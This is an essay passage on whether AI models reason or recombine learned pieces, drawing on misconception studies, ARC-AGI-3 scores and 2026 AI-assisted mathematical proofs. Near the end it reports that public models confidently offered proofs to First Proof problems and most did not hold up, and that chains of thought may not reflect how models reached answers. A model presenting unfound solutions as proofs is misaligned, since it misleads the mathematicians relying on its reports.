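Teachers would like chatbots that can play a confused student, and attempts to build them show how readily models produce such errors. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, used 60 questions about what a short program does, each based on a known beginner's misconception. Some beginners believe, for example, that a computer always checks both halves of an "and" condition, even when the first half is false. All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered every question correctly. When the prompt told them to answer as someone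 with the misconception, they gave the matching wrong answer between 85% and 97% of the time. They could work out what a confused beginner would say, but showed no sign of the confusion themselves. (Yeltekin cites the multiple-choice study as finding that models' errors do not align with students', but its figures show partial alignment.)

Smaller models can learn a misconception through training. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to solve at least 90% of a set of linear equations. They then trained the models further on worked solutions containing one of 20 errors that researchers had recorded in pupils, such as turning 2(*x* + 4) into 2*x* + 4.

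The models learned the error but also began to fail on equations where it did not apply. Adding one correct example for every four faulty ones was often enough to confine the error to the equations where it did apply. When models were trained on ten misconceptions together, their accuracy at solving equations correctly rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers suggest that training on several kinds of error helped the models distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

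When the training examples gave only the wrong final answers, the models reproduced the misconception less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. If the same holds for ordinary training, wrong answers on web pages would seldom teach a model a pupil's faulty rule unless the pages also showed the faulty step. This makes it less likely that chatbots get such rules by copying them, though fine-tuning a small model on equations is very different from training a chatbot on the web.

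Human pupils acquire these rules differently. They come to believe that 2(*x* + 4) is 2*x* + 4 from mostly correct lessons, without anyone teaching it to them. GPT-3's habit of subtracting whenever "more than" appeared is the closest parallel, since it developed without any training aimed at producing it. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely make such errors on text questions unless a prompt asks for them, so their mistakes offer little support for the description "learner-like". Smaller models' shared preferences among wrong options offer somewhat more.

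ChatGPT's false claim about the rectangle could still be the kind of mistake a learner makes. To find out, researchers could teach students to double a square's area using its diagonal, ask them to double a rectangle's area, and count how many conclude that the problem has no geometric solution.

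## What problems with no written answer show

Most puzzle experiments use problems whose answers the designers already know. If nobody has written a solution down, a model that produces one cannot have recalled all of it, though it may have recalled parts and combined them. Success on such a problem is therefore strong evidence against pure recall, but much weaker evidence about whether the model followed a template or reasoned from the problem's conditions. This evidence also depends on the solution being absent from the training text and on no person having given the model the decisive idea, both of which are harder to establish than they sound.

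### Games without instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of turn-based games that come without written rules. The player knows which actions are available but has to find out what they do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured mechanisms.

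The ARC Prize Foundation tested the ARC-AGI-3 games on about 500 members of the public. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants had one attempt at each game and the same information as the models. The foundation kept only games that at least two people had beaten. Scores depend on whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

At first the models did very badly. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported that no major laboratory's model had reached 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and two 2026 posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, give the November scores.

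| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

The hidden games had no published walkthroughs, so the models had to work out the rules by playing. In its notes, GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the game with the mechanisms, in which "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for two of them. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, which would be very unlikely if it had been trying moves at random. This is good evidence of in-context reasoning.

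The two setups differ in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, only the notes it writes carry over between turns. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to a setup that discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest turns. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical.

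Neither setup gives the model the rules of a game, so the gap between the scores has little to do with recall from training. It probably reflects how well the model keeps track of what it has found out. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one, which suggests that keeping the history of the game mattered a lot. Still, deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game, and ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should manage with the standard setup.

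Practice is a more serious concern. Some of the games are public, and developers can privately write any number of similar ones to train on. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, a page by the software company Agno, reports runs that scored 100% on public games, but the agent in those runs reused notes from earlier attempts. Such practice may not carry over to the hidden games. One entrant mentioned in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) found that results on public games did not reliably predict competition scores.

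Broader practice could teach models to try each control, note what changes, guess the goal and then plan, which would work on most games of this kind. That habit would be a solution template for exploring a game, but like trying every permitted move, it wouldn't contain any part of the next game's answer. All the games also have fixed mechanics and definite goals, so the scores don't show how the models would cope if either were missing.

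### Erdős problems that already had answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in a since-deleted social media post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers.

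Finding those papers was useful, but GPT-5 did not solve the problems. The episode also shows that a problem labeled "unsolved" may already have a published solution. If GPT-5 had written out one of the proofs without citing the paper, mathematicians might have credited it with a discovery until somebody found the original.

Researchers can guard against recall by using problems where the best known answer is a number that a model can beat. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. AlphaEvolve may have recalled the solutions it matched, but it could have recalled the improved ones only if someone had already published them and the experts had missed them.

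Another safeguard is to ask questions whose answers exist but are secret. In early 2026, mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems that they had solved themselves. They had never published the solutions, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. This attempt had a different weakness, because experts in the relevant fields worked alongside the model, although the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from the AI.

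### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem that no one had solved before. The problem is to find how many pairs of *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. In a finer grid, a point can have more. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so each inner point has 16 others at distance √65, reached by going 1 across and 8 up, 7 across and 4 down, and so on. Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √65 puts these 16 points at distance 1. Using 325, which is a sum of two squares in three ways, gives 24.

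Larger grids allow more neighbours, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better. His conjecture limits the number of pairs to at most *n*^(1 + *o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. A forum post by tedsanders, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, shared the announcement of the disproof. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction has at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero, and this exceeds the conjectured limit once *n* is large enough, however small *δ* is.

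Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, algebraic number theory. Treating the grid point *a* across and *b* up as the number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, turns the grid into a number system. Number theorists have studied far larger systems of this kind for over a century. Points taken from them can have many more pairs exactly 1 apart than a grid has. Mathematicians already knew both the number systems and the geometry problem, but nobody had used those systems to improve on the grid.

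Mathematicians considered this result different from earlier AI results. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that no previous AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he finds "exciting in itself" (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem*, 2026). Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

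### What was original in the October proofs

A single famous success doesn't show how often a model fails, but OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives some idea. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers in the release, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given an unreleased model. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers and repaired 14.

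The results don't look like they came from blind search. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by testing many candidates, and most of the others proved a general statement. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens on average. Even in that much text, random combinations of known steps would be very unlikely to produce a long, correct proof.

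The proofs vary in originality. One of the most important concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where a coordinate called the real part runs from 0 to 1. The Riemann hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none in the strip have one below 1/8.

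This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, the limit is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ if the Riemann hypothesis holds.

Leech and colleagues rate the originality of this proof as possibly "nothing much". It includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, but the contribution stated in the paper is making two existing comparison methods compatible. The result still astonished the number theorist Frank Calegari, because nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. A proof can evidently be surprising even if its ingredients are not, which is close to what the composition view would predict.

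The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe that way. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems like colouring a map on which every border has a rule, such as "if this region is red, that one must be blue". Each colour on one side allows exactly one colour on the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour for one region and following the rules from there. But the conjecture implies that, with enough colours, no fast method can reliably distinguish maps where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from maps where none obeys more than 1%. (This assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard belief that some problems have no fast solution.) Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints can be extremely hard even if one accepts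 a poor approximation.

Proofs in this field often depend on an error-correcting code, which encodes a message with enough repetition that a checker can detect faults by looking at a few places. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the conjecture for years. On the night of the release, she sent her first impressions to her husband, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the long code and the short code specialists already knew. She also found the paper horribly written and thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

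Her judgement carries weight because she knew the existing codes well. But it was a first reaction to a proof that hardly anyone had understood yet, and a closer reading could find familiar ingredients in it. Looking for a new code was also an established strategy. In September, Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two students had published a proof of a weaker conjecture, and Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that they used a new code. They rushed to publish after hearing rumours that OpenAI already had a proof, so the model is unlikely to have learned from their paper. The model may therefore have followed an established strategy in deciding to build a code, but that strategy did not supply the code it built.

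Two more results from October bear on originality. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is the question of whether a single procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions by defining the whole numbers inside the fractions with a certain kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need one. The model also found a positive answer to the unitary synthesis problem, a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had posed with a colleague in 2007. Most specialists had expected a negative answer, so a model that merely repeated expert opinion would have tried to prove that instead.

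### How Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the centre line, and Claude drew on earlier research to raise that figure to 67.2%.

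On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the check, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

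The main idea is that a polynomial's degree limits how many roots it can have. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, counting repeated roots separately, so it can have triple roots at no more than four points. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov used this limit to show that a set of points is small, by building a polynomial of low degree with a root repeated many times at each point. His method proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

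Derivatives can detect repeated roots. For example, (*x* − 3)² has a double root at 3, and its derivative, 2(*x* − 3), is also zero there. But there is no ordinary way to differentiate the number 12, so the method does not carry over to whole numbers and primes, and Alpöge needed a substitute for the repetition.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account of how he and Claude found the proof. They had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and Alpöge guided the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. There they considered theta lifts, a known operation that turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a root, so a chain of lifts can stand in for a root repeated many times. For a sum over the prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X*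 lifts, which is a thousand lifts if *X* is a million.

Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature. Alpöge was amazed by the use of such long chains of lifts in place of repeated roots. The approach again combines known parts, but it is hard to see how a template could have supplied it, since nobody had made the method work for whole numbers. Alpöge chose the direction, and he writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. His account is the best available description of who contributed what, though it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

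Other mathematicians have had little time to judge the proof's originality, because they first have to understand it. Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers that lists the published results the proof relies on. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests a comparison with "Move 37", a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

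Aaronson's (2026) title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocks the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots", which portrays language models as stitching together text without understanding it. The joke is a good reply to the claim that models only repeat what they have read, but a weaker reply to the claim that they assemble learned pieces.

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s, and OpenAI published another later that day. For a 2-by-2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants of large tables are fairly quick to compute, and the conjecture is that permanents are not. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proofs give different lower limits on the amount of arithmetic required,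 growing like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) and exp((log *n*)^(5/4)). The difference suggests that the companies did not simply find the same argument.

### What a finished proof leaves out

Every step of a proof written in Lean follows from standard rules of logic, whether a person or a model found it, so familiar steps can't show that a model was only following patterns. Each point in a proof allows a vast number of steps, and most lead nowhere. The dispute over improvising is about how the model chose among them, which is mostly missing from the published record.

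Only ten of the October proofs come with OpenAI's prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI calls these summaries reasoning traces, but Leech and colleagues reject the label because the text is compressed. For nearly all the October results, outsiders therefore can't answer Mitchell's questions about how many wrong paths a model tried and how it recognised the right one. Even a complete chain of thought might not settle these questions, since it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

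The proofs also don't show where the ideas came from. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that he and Alpöge had already made significant progress on it and that rumours of their unpublished method had reached OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Whoever is right, an idea can reach a model through a prompt without appearing in its training text. Seeing the full prompts would help to settle such disputes.

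The models behind these proofs may also work differently from the chatbots people use. The unit distance and October results came from unreleased models, and OpenAI has indicated that the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more computation than the others. In the First Proof challenge, the public models GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently offered proofs for all ten problems, but The Sociable reports that only two held up when experts examined them. Newer public models are much stronger, but the eight failed proofs show that a model can write something that reads like a solution even when it hasn't found one.
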